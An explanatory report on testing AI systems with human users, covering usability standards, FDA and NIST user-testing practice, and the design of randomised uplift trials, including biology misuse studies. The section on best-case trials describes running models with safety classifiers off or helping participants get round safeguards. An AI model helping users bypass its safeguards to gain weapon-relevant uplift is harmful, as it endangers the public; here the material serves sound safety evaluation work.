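# Testing AI systems with the people who use them: user trials as a complement to capability benchmarks

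## What benchmarks measure and what user trials measure

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score an AI model without a human user. In a user trial, researchers recruit people and measure how well they do a task with an AI system. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone with access to a new model can rerun them the day it is released. User trials take longer and cost more. They grew out of the older practice of testing products such as medical devices and voting machines with the people who will use them.

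Benchmarks and user trials can give different results for the same model. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child. The chatbot can work out the right dose if it is given the child's weight and the strength of the bottle. But the parent may forget to mention the weight, misread milligrams as millilitres in a correct reply, or distrust the reply and give the same amount as last winter. The child then gets the wrong dose, even though the model would pass a benchmark question on dosing.

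For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked each of two models 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, 50 times each. They then had online workers answer the questions by chatting with a model. In more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o, the stronger model, had answered correctly all 50 times, the person submitted a wrong answer. The model had given the right answer in 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. The problem often began with the first message. In 69% of the conversations the person had not closely restated the question, and people commonly asked a related question that left out a necessary fact. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, and a current one might ask for the missing fact, so the percentages are probably out of date. But a benchmark that always supplies the complete question cannot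 detect failures like these.

### Usability as an outcome of use

Product testers have a standard definition of usability, set out in part 11 of the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11:2018, confirmed in 2023). Usability is the degree to which specified users can reach specified goals with a product, system or service, judged by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. It is therefore an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, and a claim that a chatbot is usable is incomplete unless it states for whom, for what purpose and in what setting.

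For the dosing chatbot, the specified users might be parents with no medical training, and the specified goal might be a safe dose for a particular child. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their surroundings. Here, that means a parent with a phone, a half-empty bottle and a crying child. ISO separates goals from tasks, which matters more for AI than for most products. A goal is an intended outcome, regardless of how it is reached, and a task is a particular way of reaching it. A chatbot can replace the task (reading a dosing chart) without changing the goal, so a tester who scores chart-reading will miss what changed.

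Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals, for instance the share of parents who arrive at the right dose and also learn how long to wait before the next one. Efficiency is the resources used, such as time, effort or money, relative to the result. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. Satisfaction ratings can mislead when the system is a chatbot, because a parent who has just measured out the wrong dose may well report being very satisfied. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to detect, and that outside correction may arrive late.

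ISO also has a term for what the parent did, "use error", which means an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term includes failing to finish the task but excludes system malfunctions. ISO prefers it to "user error" because it does not blame the user. With chatbots, use errors can be hard to distinguish from malfunctions. If the parent leaves out the weight and the chatbot names a dose anyway, the mistake could be either. Researchers running a user trial don't have to decide which, because they count the wrong dose either way.

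### Tests for repair and tests for judgement

Usability BoK, a reference site for usability practitioners, sorts evaluations by purpose. A formative evaluation takes place during design and development to find and remove problems. A summative evaluation judges a complete or nearly complete product against stated measures under realistic conditions.

Suppose the chatbot's developer watches six parents use an early version, notices that four never mention the child's weight, and makes the chatbot ask for it. That is formative work, and six parents are enough to reveal the problem. They are far too few to show what share of parents in general will get the dose right. Nor can the developer pool results from before and after the repair, because they describe different products. For a summative test the developer has to hold the product still, recruit new parents who resemble the intended users,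 and decide beforehand what counts as success. Typical measures, according to Usability BoK, are task completion, time on task, error rates and satisfaction, and the procedure resembles a controlled experiment. Testers commonly note problems and interview participants along the way, but those observations are not the verdict. (Practitioners call a reference measurement from such a test a "usability benchmark". People produce it, so it is a different thing from a capability benchmark.)

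An evaluation that helps decide whether to release a model is summative, even if its organisers also hope to learn what to fix.

### Uplift and the randomised trial

A summative test might find that 80 of 100 parents reach the right dose with the chatbot, but it does not measure how many would have done so with a search engine. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the AI and what they achieve without it. An uplift trial is a user trial that estimates this difference using a comparison group.

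"Uplift" has been used in different senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research institute RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Many writers also take the word to imply improvement, though uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the label "human uplift study" a misnomer because it implies a gain that some of these studies don't find.

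To estimate an AI system's effect on users' results, researchers need a control group that does the same tasks without the system, often with ordinary internet access. They also need to assign participants to groups at random. In a hypothetical chatbot trial with 200 parents, if the parents chose their own groups, the keen and technically skilled ones might pick the chatbot, and their better results would partly reflect their enthusiasm and skill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

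| Group | Right dose | Wrong dose or none | Total | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Control group, web search only | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

The completion rate is the share of participants who finish the task to the set standard. The risk ratio is the completion rate with the AI divided by the rate without it, here 80% / 50% = 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no uplift, and a ratio below 1 would mean the chatbot made parents worse at the task. Readers also need the two rates, because the ratio doesn't show the starting level. For example, 8 successes in 1,000 against 5 in 1,000 would give the same ratio.

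Another 200 parents would have produced slightly different counts. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. For a risk ratio the usual calculation works on the natural logarithm:

ln(1.6) ± 1.96 × √(1/80 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = 0.470 ± 0.219

Converting both ends back from logarithms gives an interval from 1.29 to 1.99. The whole interval is above 1, so these counts would be unlikely if the chatbot made no difference. A trial with 20 parents in each group and the same completion rates would also give a ratio of 1.6, but its interval would run from 0.98 to 2.61, which includes 1, the value for no effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports a ratio of 4.16 between the accuracy of novices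 with AI models and that of novices with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such a result. A finding that doesn't fit the template usually claims more than its trial supports. For the invented trial, the statement would be roughly: "Among parents answering one dosing question in a single session, assignment to the chatbot rather than web search multiplied the share who reached the right dose by an estimated 1.6 (1.29 to 1.99). Any wider claim needs further evidence."

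### Three kinds of validity

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. A trial with a narrow interval can still mislead in other ways, which researchers classify as threats to validity.

A study has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a trial of a chatbot that helps people work out children's medicine doses might score whether they write the right dose on a form. Some of them may still draw the wrong dose into the syringe, so the trial may overstate how much the chatbot helps children.

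Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference between the groups. If parents in the control group use a chatbot on their own phones, which researchers call contamination, the estimated effect of the AI usually shrinks. The estimate also shrinks if the weaker parents drop out of the control group, because those who remain make the group look better than it was.

External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, places and versions of the system. A trial in which parents with degrees used last spring's model in a quiet room may not predict how well tired parents will do with this winter's model.

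Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. If a trial's randomisation is flawless but its measure is badly chosen, the result will be trustworthy but not useful.

### From the model alone to everyday use

Evidence about an AI system can come from tests of the model alone, controlled user trials, or field studies, in which researchers observe people doing their own work in their usual setting. Performance can fall or rise from each of these to the next.

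Benchmark scores for a model alone are precise, easy to repeat and directly comparable across many models, but they relate less closely to what people do with AI. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) draws on survey data and usage logs to identify six common uses of AI, including summarising, reviewing work and finding information, and finds suitable benchmarks for only four of them.

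When a person uses a model, performance can suffer from the losses already described and also from poor elicitation, meaning that the person fails to get the model's best performance out of it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that participants in a laboratory trial may have struggled to draw out abilities that benchmarks had shown. People can also improve on a model's results. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model working alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a person using it answered correctly. In 49% of those conversations with GPT-4o, the model itself had produced the right answer, which suggests that the person's prompting helped. In others, the person recognised the model's mistake and overruled it. People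 using a model can therefore do better or worse than its benchmark score.

In a pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tested applications with both preset prompts and human testers, and had annotators label the conversations. Which method produced the higher risk score varied by application. On a scale with a maximum of 10, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 with preset prompts and 3.56 with human testers following an everyday scenario. An application for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.29 and 3.58 respectively. There were only eight preset prompts for the meal planner and three for the television application, too few to reliably estimate the size of either gap. NIST calls the sessions with everyday scenarios "field testing", but they were closer to a controlled user trial than to a field study because the testers had assigned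 tasks.

Results change again when testing moves from the test room to ordinary life. Users have more time, practice and colleagues to ask, but they also have distractions, and nobody has told them to try hard. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) draws on a long-standing observation in social science that field studies are the most realistic, but that realism can make measurement less precise and results harder to generalize to other settings. This trade-off is severe for AI. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, report that longer and more realistic designs run a higher risk of contamination, because AI tools are widely available to the control group.

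### The question for safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world. According to the report, understanding the safety risks requires examining how different users interact with a system and what happens as a result.

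The gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it matters differently depending on the danger. When the worry is that well-meaning people will come to harm, as with the dosing chatbot, a benchmark can make a product look safer than it is, and a trial with ordinary parents reveals the difference. When the worry is that a malicious person will get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the same gap looks reassuring, but it may not last. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned against confusing how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. A decision to release a model also affects those later users, whom an uplift trial doesn't measure.

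## How medical devices, health records and voting machines are tested with users

Makers of infusion pumps, hospital record systems and voting machines already run summative user tests because a regulator or certifier asks for them. Testers of medical devices look for dangerous mistakes and their causes, while the test designed for voting machines gives each machine scores that must reach a set level.

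### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recommendations on testing medical devices with users. The International Electrotechnical Commission also has a standard for this, IEC 62366-1, which the consultancy Emergo by UL (2023) describes as a general blueprint that regulators outside the US widely accept. Both involve roughly the same steps. The manufacturer specifies who will use the device and where, works out which uses could be hazardous, improves the design through formative tests, and then tests the final version with users. The FDA calls this last step human factors validation. Its recommendations are not binding, but it generally wants to see the validation results if mistakes in using a device could cause serious harm.

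The manufacturer starts by listing everyone who will handle the device, including the people who install and clean it. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) treats two groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. Adults and children are therefore separate groups, and so are nurses and patients. Diabetes can damage eyesight and the nerves in the hands, so a test of a glucose meter should include people with those problems.

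Critical tasks are those that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or skips them. Engineers usually define risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but FDA gives more weight to severity because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and many errors are found only by watching people use the device. Testing should therefore cover tasks in which a rare mistake could kill a patient, but can omit those in which mistakes are common but harmless.

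During the test, participants perform every critical task on the final design. The moderator does not help them or ask them to think aloud. Thinking aloud is useful in formative tests, but people don't narrate their actions in ordinary use. Participants can consult the manual if they would normally have it, but nobody tells them to. If nurses will use the device in dim light among competing alarms, the test room should have both. Training should match what real users will get, and some time should pass between training and the test (an hour for some devices, a day or more for others) because people forget. The manufacturer's employees cannot take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

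The testers decide beforehand what counts as success on each task. They record use errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but catches it before it does harm. Afterwards they interview each participant about what went wrong. The interviews cannot replace the observations, because a participant may make several errors without noticing any and have no complaints.

### Judging errors by their cause

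The manufacturer has to trace each error or close call to its cause and consider how much harm it could do, but FDA does not set an acceptable error rate. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, American users type a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms, which could lead to the wrong therapy and serious injury or death. The users cannot tell which unit the device expects, so the remedy is to make the unit more noticeable and test again to check that this works.

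FDA prefers to fix a use error with a design that makes it impossible, such as a connector that fits only the right port. Alarms and other safeguards come next, followed by warnings and training, which depend on the user remembering them. A manufacturer that finds a serious error needs evidence that its change reduces the risk, and cannot simply promise better instructions or a correction in the next version. A validation test that reveals design flaws in effect becomes another formative test.

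Some risk always remains. In another of FDA's examples, several people testing a glucose meter prick a finger without first using a disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept this remaining risk because further design changes would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger. By the same reasoning, a single participant's mistake could require a redesign if it might be fatal and a better screen would prevent it.

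This approach gives a lot of influence to whoever explains the errors. A manufacturer can attribute a mistake to the test's artificial conditions. For example, participants may not check an expiry date because they don't expect test materials to be out of date. The FDA accepts such explanations but warns that many of them may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

### The minimum of 15 participants

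FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The number predates the 2016 guidance. Citeline's *Human Factors* notes that a trade publication reported it in 2009 and that it applied to summative tests.

FDA's justification is a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner then took 100 samples of each of several smaller sizes from this group and counted how many of the known usability problems each sample would have found.

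| People in the sample | Average share of problems found | Lowest share in any sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Each participant beyond the 15th reveals very few new problems. The FDA treats 15 as a practical minimum but acknowledges that no formula gives the correct number for a particular device, because some problems are harder to notice and some users are more likely to run into them. The evidence for this minimum comes from only one piece of software, which was not a medical device, and it concerns how many people are needed to find problems, not to measure how common they are.

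The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency's core expectations are unchanged. Another consultancy, Research Collective, lists three changes: new definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of a sample report outline. None affects the number of participants, so the minimum of 15 presumably still applies.

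### Electronic health records

In the US, electronic health records have gone through a federal certification programme. Its 2014 rules required developers to apply a user-centred design process to functions that affect safety, such as ordering drugs, and to report the results of summative tests with users. The 2015 edition also required at least 10 test participants for each function.

Compliance with the earlier rules was poor. In *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, Ratwani, Benda and colleagues (2015) examined reports from 41 vendors whose products had been certified. About a third (34%) did not state their design process, although the rules required it. The rules did not yet set a minimum number of participants, but 63% of the vendors tested with fewer than the 15 that the researchers used as the standard, and only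 22% tested with at least 15 people who had clinical backgrounds. The certifiers approved these products anyway, and outsiders could discover the problem only because the programme published the reports.

### Voting machines

Ballots are secret, so nobody can check whether a vote cast on a voting machine matches what the voter wanted. NIST's *Usability Performance Benchmarks* (2007) solves this by telling test participants how to vote. Each person receives written instructions for a made-up ballot with 20 contests and parties named after colours. The instructions include writing in a name, skipping a contest and choosing fewer candidates than the ballot allows. They add up to 28 voting choices, which testers can mark as right or wrong. If a participant asks for help, the moderator reads out a scripted refusal.

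NIST was developing this test for the federal guidelines on voting systems, and proposed three measures with a pass mark for each:

- **Total Completion Score:** the percentage of participants who manage to cast a ballot. The pass mark is 98%.
- **Voter Inclusion Index:** the average accuracy minus 85%, divided by three times the standard deviation (a measure of how much accuracy varies between participants). The pass mark is 0.35.
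- **Perfect Ballot Index:** the number of ballots without any error divided by the number with at least one. The pass mark is 2.33, which corresponds to 70% of ballots being perfect.

A machine scores lower on the second measure if it works well for most people but very badly for a few. The third can expose a single design fault that causes many voters to make one error each, even though those errors would hardly affect the average. NIST tried the test on four machines that had been used in elections.

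| Machine | Cast a ballot | Average accuracy (standard deviation) | Voter Inclusion Index, 95% interval | Perfect ballots | Perfect Ballot Index, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 52 | 95.0% (11) | 0.19 to 0.41 | 29 of 50 | 0.79 to 2.40 |
| B | 42 of 42 | 96.0% (6) | 0.49 to 0.85 | 24 of 42 | 0.73 to 2.44 |
| C | 43 of 43 | 92.4% (13) | 0.08 to 0.30 | 15 of 43 | 0.29 to 1.00 |
| D | 47 of 50 | 92.4% (19) | 0.03 to 0.22 | 31 of 47 | 1.07 to 3.52 |

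A machine fails a measure only if its whole confidence interval is below the pass mark. Machines A and B therefore pass all three measures. Machine D had the largest share of perfect ballots but fails the Voter Inclusion Index because some of its users made many mistakes. NIST also asked participants how confident they were, but decided against a pass mark for confidence because the answers did not distinguish good machines from bad ones. Machine B, for example, had the highest accuracy but the lowest average confidence.

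A machine can pass more easily in a small test because having fewer participants widens the confidence interval, and the rule for passing uses the interval's upper end. Machine A passes the Perfect Ballot Index although only 58% of its ballots were perfect. With the same percentage among 100 ballots, the upper end of its interval would be about 2.05, which is too low to pass. NIST requires laboratories to use at least 100 participants, partly to get narrower intervals.

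To check whether the test was repeatable, NIST ran it four times on one machine, with the same administrators and 45 to 52 new participants each time. The shares of perfect ballots were 68%, 54%, 45% and 58%. NIST judged the results repeatable because the confidence intervals overlapped, although a separate test of accuracy found a marginal difference between the first and third runs. But intervals from such small runs are wide and overlap easily. Under the proposed pass marks, the machine would pass all three measures in the fourth run but fail at least one in each of the others. So NIST showed that the scores were broadly similar across runs, but not that the machine would get the same verdict each time. None of the runs had 100 participants, and none took place at a second laboratory.

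NIST's participants were also younger and better educated than voters in general. NIST chose them deliberately because it reasoned that a machine that confuses them has a design problem. The current federal guidelines call for a wider range of participants. According to NIST's *CIF for Voting Systems*, manufacturers have to test with at least eight people from each of several groups, including blind voters, voters with low vision, voters with limited dexterity, speakers of other languages and poll workers. The laboratories that certify the machines still use 100 participants.

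### The common report format

"CIF" stands for Common Industry Format, a standard way to report a usability test. The 2006 edition, ISO/IEC 25062, covers how to report a test and not how to run one, and according to GlobalSpec it suits summative tests only. ISO (2025) has replaced it with an edition that covers several kinds of evaluation. NIST's version for voting machines, which follows the 2006 edition, shows how much a tester has to disclose:

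- the exact version of the product, and any differences from the version submitted for certification
- the features tested, and why the tester chose them
- who ran the test, and their qualifications
- the number and characteristics of the participants, how the tester recruited and paid them, and how they differed from the people the tester had hoped to recruit
- the tasks, the reasons for choosing them, and the instructions given to participants
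- the criteria for success on each task, and the other measures
- the location, equipment and settings
- the method of analysis and the results

The description of the method should be detailed enough for another organisation to repeat the study. Disclosing the method lets readers recognise a bad test, though the health record vendors showed that it doesn't prevent one.

### How well these methods fit AI

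Much of this applies to AI systems with little change. Someone testing the dosing chatbot could recruit parents and nurses as separate groups, choose tasks by how much harm a mistake would do, and let participants work without coaching. The tester could check the dose in the syringe instead of asking parents how confident they feel, and trace each wrong dose to its cause.

The first difficulty is that developers often update AI models after testing, while a device stays the same. The FDA has rules for modified devices, but they don't suit chatbots well. At the FDA's town hall for manufacturers, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff said that a manufacturer does not need to submit a new user test if it improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions without changing the user interface. It does need to submit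 one if it replaces an infusion pump's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen and new menus.

For the user, an update to a chatbot's model is more like the new touchscreen than the first case, even though every button stays where it was. FDA defines the user interface as everything through which the user and the device interact, and with a chatbot that is mostly the replies. A new model might omit the question about the child's weight, or bury the dose in a longer answer. FDA also lets manufacturers limit a retest to the parts of a device that a modification affects. A chatbot's developer often can't tell which replies an update will affect, so retesting all the critical tasks would be safer.

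A chatbot can also give different replies to the same question. Every participant in NIST's test saw the same ballot, so differences in results on the same machine came mainly from the participants. In a chatbot trial, the replies can also cause differences, so testers need to save the conversations to separate the two causes. A dangerous reply that occurs in one conversation in 50 will probably not appear in a trial of fifteen sessions.

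Under NIST's procedure, a laboratory that tests a new machine also tests a reference machine whose scores it already knows. If the reference machine's scores have shifted, the cause is likely to be the participants or the procedure. AI testers could use an older model in the same way if its developer keeps it available and unchanged.

Open-ended use is harder to test. A manufacturer can list the critical tasks for an infusion pump because the pump has an intended use, and the 2025 report format also applies to products ISO describes as "used for predefined tasks". People use a general chatbot for medicine, law, homework and much else, and no tester could list every task in which a mistake might be serious. Testers can still choose the most dangerous tasks they can think of, but a good result on those is weak evidence about the rest.

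Deliberate misuse needs a different test. The FDA's definition of use error excludes sabotage and reckless use that no reasonable design could prevent, and its validation tests are designed for users who are trying to use the device correctly. In a trial of whether a chatbot helps people make a weapon, success is the dangerous outcome, so a confusing interface would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Such a trial also needs a control group, which the FDA and NIST tests do not have.

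## Specifying the users, the tasks and the conditions

A specification sets out in writing who will take part in a user trial, what they will do and under what conditions. A general chatbot has no single intended use, so researchers testing one have to start from the decision that the result will inform.

### Typical use and best-case use

The kind of trial a developer needs depends on what it is deciding. A developer deciding whether to offer the dosing chatbot to parents needs to know how well ordinary parents do with it now, but one deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon needs to know how well a determined person could do in, say, two years, after more practice with AI.

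| Choice | Typical use now | Best-case use later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A cross-section of the people who will use the product | Motivated people who are already good with AI |
| Training in AI | Only what the product itself provides | As much as the schedule allows |
| Models and tools | The product as released | The strongest models, with extra tools |
| Safeguards | On | Off, or with help to get round them |
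| Time and pay | What people would normally spend | Long sessions, with bonuses for success |

Nobody can recruit people from two years in the future, so the right-hand column is only an approximation. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* partly approximated future use by giving participants four hours of AI training and models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The paper warns against using its result as a worst-case estimate, because novices will become more skilled with AI and other people may build better tools around the models.

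### Experience in the field and skill with AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining the users by both their expertise in the field and their skill with AI, which are distinct. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data, in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with a model. They estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI. The highest correlation they found between the two was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Even at 0.79, ability when working alone would leave about 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained (1 − 0.79²). The questions covered only maths, physics and moral reasoning, so the correlation may differ in other fields.

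The word "novice" needs a definition. The laboratory trial accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in three relevant techniques. Zhang and colleagues relied on what participants reported about their own backgrounds. They recruited ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python. Some of these biology novices already had experience in evaluating language models and writing prompts.

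Screening works best when applicants can't guess which answers will get them in. A short knowledge test is more reliable than asking people to rate themselves. To measure AI skill, researchers might give applicants a practical exercise on a subject unrelated to the trial, such as getting a chatbot to plan a journey with several constraints.

Researchers can measure participants' skill at using AI, then select for it, train participants in it, or group them by it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, suggests giving any training to both the AI group and the control group. If only the AI group is trained, those participants may also pick up knowledge of the subject, which would inflate the apparent effect of the AI. In the laboratory trial, researchers trained everyone before assigning them to groups, and the training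 used no examples from the tasks.

A few hours of training don't make someone an expert user. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis suggesting that earlier research was too pessimistic about human–AI teams. A trial with a single short session gives people little chance to learn.

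Grouping means sorting people by skill and then randomly assigning them within each skill group, so that the AI and control groups contain a similar mix of skill levels. Researchers can then report results separately for skilled and unskilled users, though these estimates will be less precise because each group has fewer people.

### People who stand in for the real users

Researchers sometimes can't recruit the people they want to study. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, for example, used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The effect of that substitution is hard to predict. Riedl and Weidmann found that AI helped the least able people most, which suggests students might gain more than lawyers. But lawyers may ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. Without evidence on how the substitution affects the results, researchers can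 draw conclusions only about law students.

Students who stand in for attackers may be just as clever, but they haven't spent months on a plan, they have no accomplices, and they stop when the session ends. If the students fail, a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

Companies sometimes use their own employees as participants, and some trials admit only people with security clearance. McCaslin and colleagues point out that AI company staff may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that people with clearance may know more about the subject. If such people fail even with the AI, their failure is better evidence about less skilled attackers than a failure by students. But a small uplift among them is less reassuring, because they may do well without the AI and have little room to improve, while a beginner might gain a lot.

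*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between types of attacker. A lone person gets information and help with troubleshooting but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool its skills and equipment. A state already has experts, so its relative uplift may be small, yet a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise.

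### Choosing tasks

For typical use, the tasks should be a sample of what people really do. Researchers can collect examples from helpline calls, work records or interviews, sort them into types, and draw some at random from each type. They should also deliberately include rare but dangerous cases, and report those results separately so that an average doesn't hide them.

The choice of tasks can decide the result. Riedl and Weidmann also examined an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and could not discuss it. They did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. A researcher could therefore make that AI look helpful or harmful by changing the proportion of questions it got wrong. The number of questions matters too. People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone in all three parts of the experiment, but when Riedl and Weidmann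 treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, that finding held for two parts and not for the third, a set of logic problems.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives five criteria for choosing the task in a misuse trial, with the most important first. The task should be safe even if participants make mistakes. Few or none of the control group should be able to finish it. It should resemble something the attacker in question would do, with the equipment they would have. It should divide into parts, and success should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

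The second criterion is hard to meet. In their own pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of the five people without AI completed the three-day task within two attempts, compared with four of the five who had it (staff helped people who got stuck). That left little room to detect uplift. A task can also be too hard. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only nine of 153 participants completed the core sequence of tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. A trial can't detect much if almost everyone fails with or without the AI, so researchers need to check the difficulty in a pilot.

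### Long tasks and untested routes

Splitting a long task into stages shows where people get stuck and reveals effects that a single pass or fail would hide. In the laboratory trial, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These 21 results aren't independent, because someone who gives up early is also missing from every later step of that task.

Small gains can add up over several stages. Suppose a task has five stages and people pass each one 60% of the time without AI and 70% of the time with it. If the stages are independent, the chances of finishing are:

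0.6⁵ = 7.8% without AI, and 0.7⁵ = 16.8% with AI

The risk ratio is about 1.17 for each stage but 2.2 for the whole task. Real stages are rarely independent, since a careful person tends to do well in all of them, so this calculation can't replace a test of the full task.

Researchers also have to decide whether people who fail a stage can continue. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting them, which gives data on every stage from every participant. But the trial then no longer tests whether one person could get through the whole sequence. In the 2025 laboratory trial, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. That is closer to reality, but only the more successful participants attempted the later task.

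A trial also cannot test whether AI helps participants obtain things the researchers have already given them. The laboratory trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, so it could not measure whether AI helps people obtain equipment and materials. For one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper describing the key method. They note that this probably reduced the possible uplift, because the AI might have helped participants find the paper.

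No trial can cover every way of reaching a goal. If a chatbot doesn't help people break into a company's network through its login page, it may still help them write a convincing email that gets an employee to reveal a password. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that in misuse trials generally, finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. A specification should therefore list the routes the researchers considered, identify the ones they tested, and explain why they left out the rest. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees described a trade-off between testing a whole route and studying one step closely. Many of them doubted that how well people plan an attack on paper is good evidence of how well they would carry one out.

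### The objection to assigned tasks

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman object to assigning tasks at all when what counts as a good answer depends mainly on the person's own situation. One doctor may want a summary of a patient's records to look for chronic conditions, while another wants to know whether a new drug would be dangerous. A summary that suits the first may leave out what the second needs. Someone who summarises records because a researcher asked them to has neither purpose. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that evaluation is best when users do it themselves, at the moment they need the result, with tools that help them check it. They think advance tests can reveal problems but can't establish that a system will work well.

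The main reason to assign tasks is that it makes comparison possible. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an organisation that evaluates AI models, every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If participants had brought their own programs, some would have been much easier to improve than others, and the results would have had no common scale.

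Users are also poor judges of some errors. A doctor who reads a summary can't tell what is missing without going back to the records. Much of Doshi-Velez and Glassman's paper is about ways to show users what a summary has left out.

Their objection is strongest for work such as summarising and generating ideas, where people want different things. It has less force when the right answer, such as a safe dose, doesn't depend on the user's preferences. They also accept that testing in advance can give confidence in a narrow, repetitive use, such as summarising notes for one hospital department. In other cases, researchers can score people on assigned tasks and then watch them use the AI for something of their own.

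### Setting the conditions

A trial's time limit should suit the decision it will inform, since a worried parent may spend five minutes with a chatbot while an attacker could spend months. Zhang and colleagues gave people up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The 2025 laboratory trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants by the hour, with bonuses for reaching milestones, because many attackers would be highly motivated. But bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants doing written tasks by the hour with no bonus, and argue that they therefore had little to gain from breaking the rules. This makes the comparison more reliable, but participants without a bonus probably try less hard than an attacker would.

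People rarely use AI on its own. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so banning it would have made the test much less realistic. Equipment also matters. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it often told people to press a red button on machines that had none.

Using several models in a trial lets people check one against another. This suits a question about what AI in general makes possible, but not a decision about releasing a particular model. The specification should name exact versions, because results go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments where a mid-2025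 model had recommended the wrong ones, so the trial's result may not hold for newer models.

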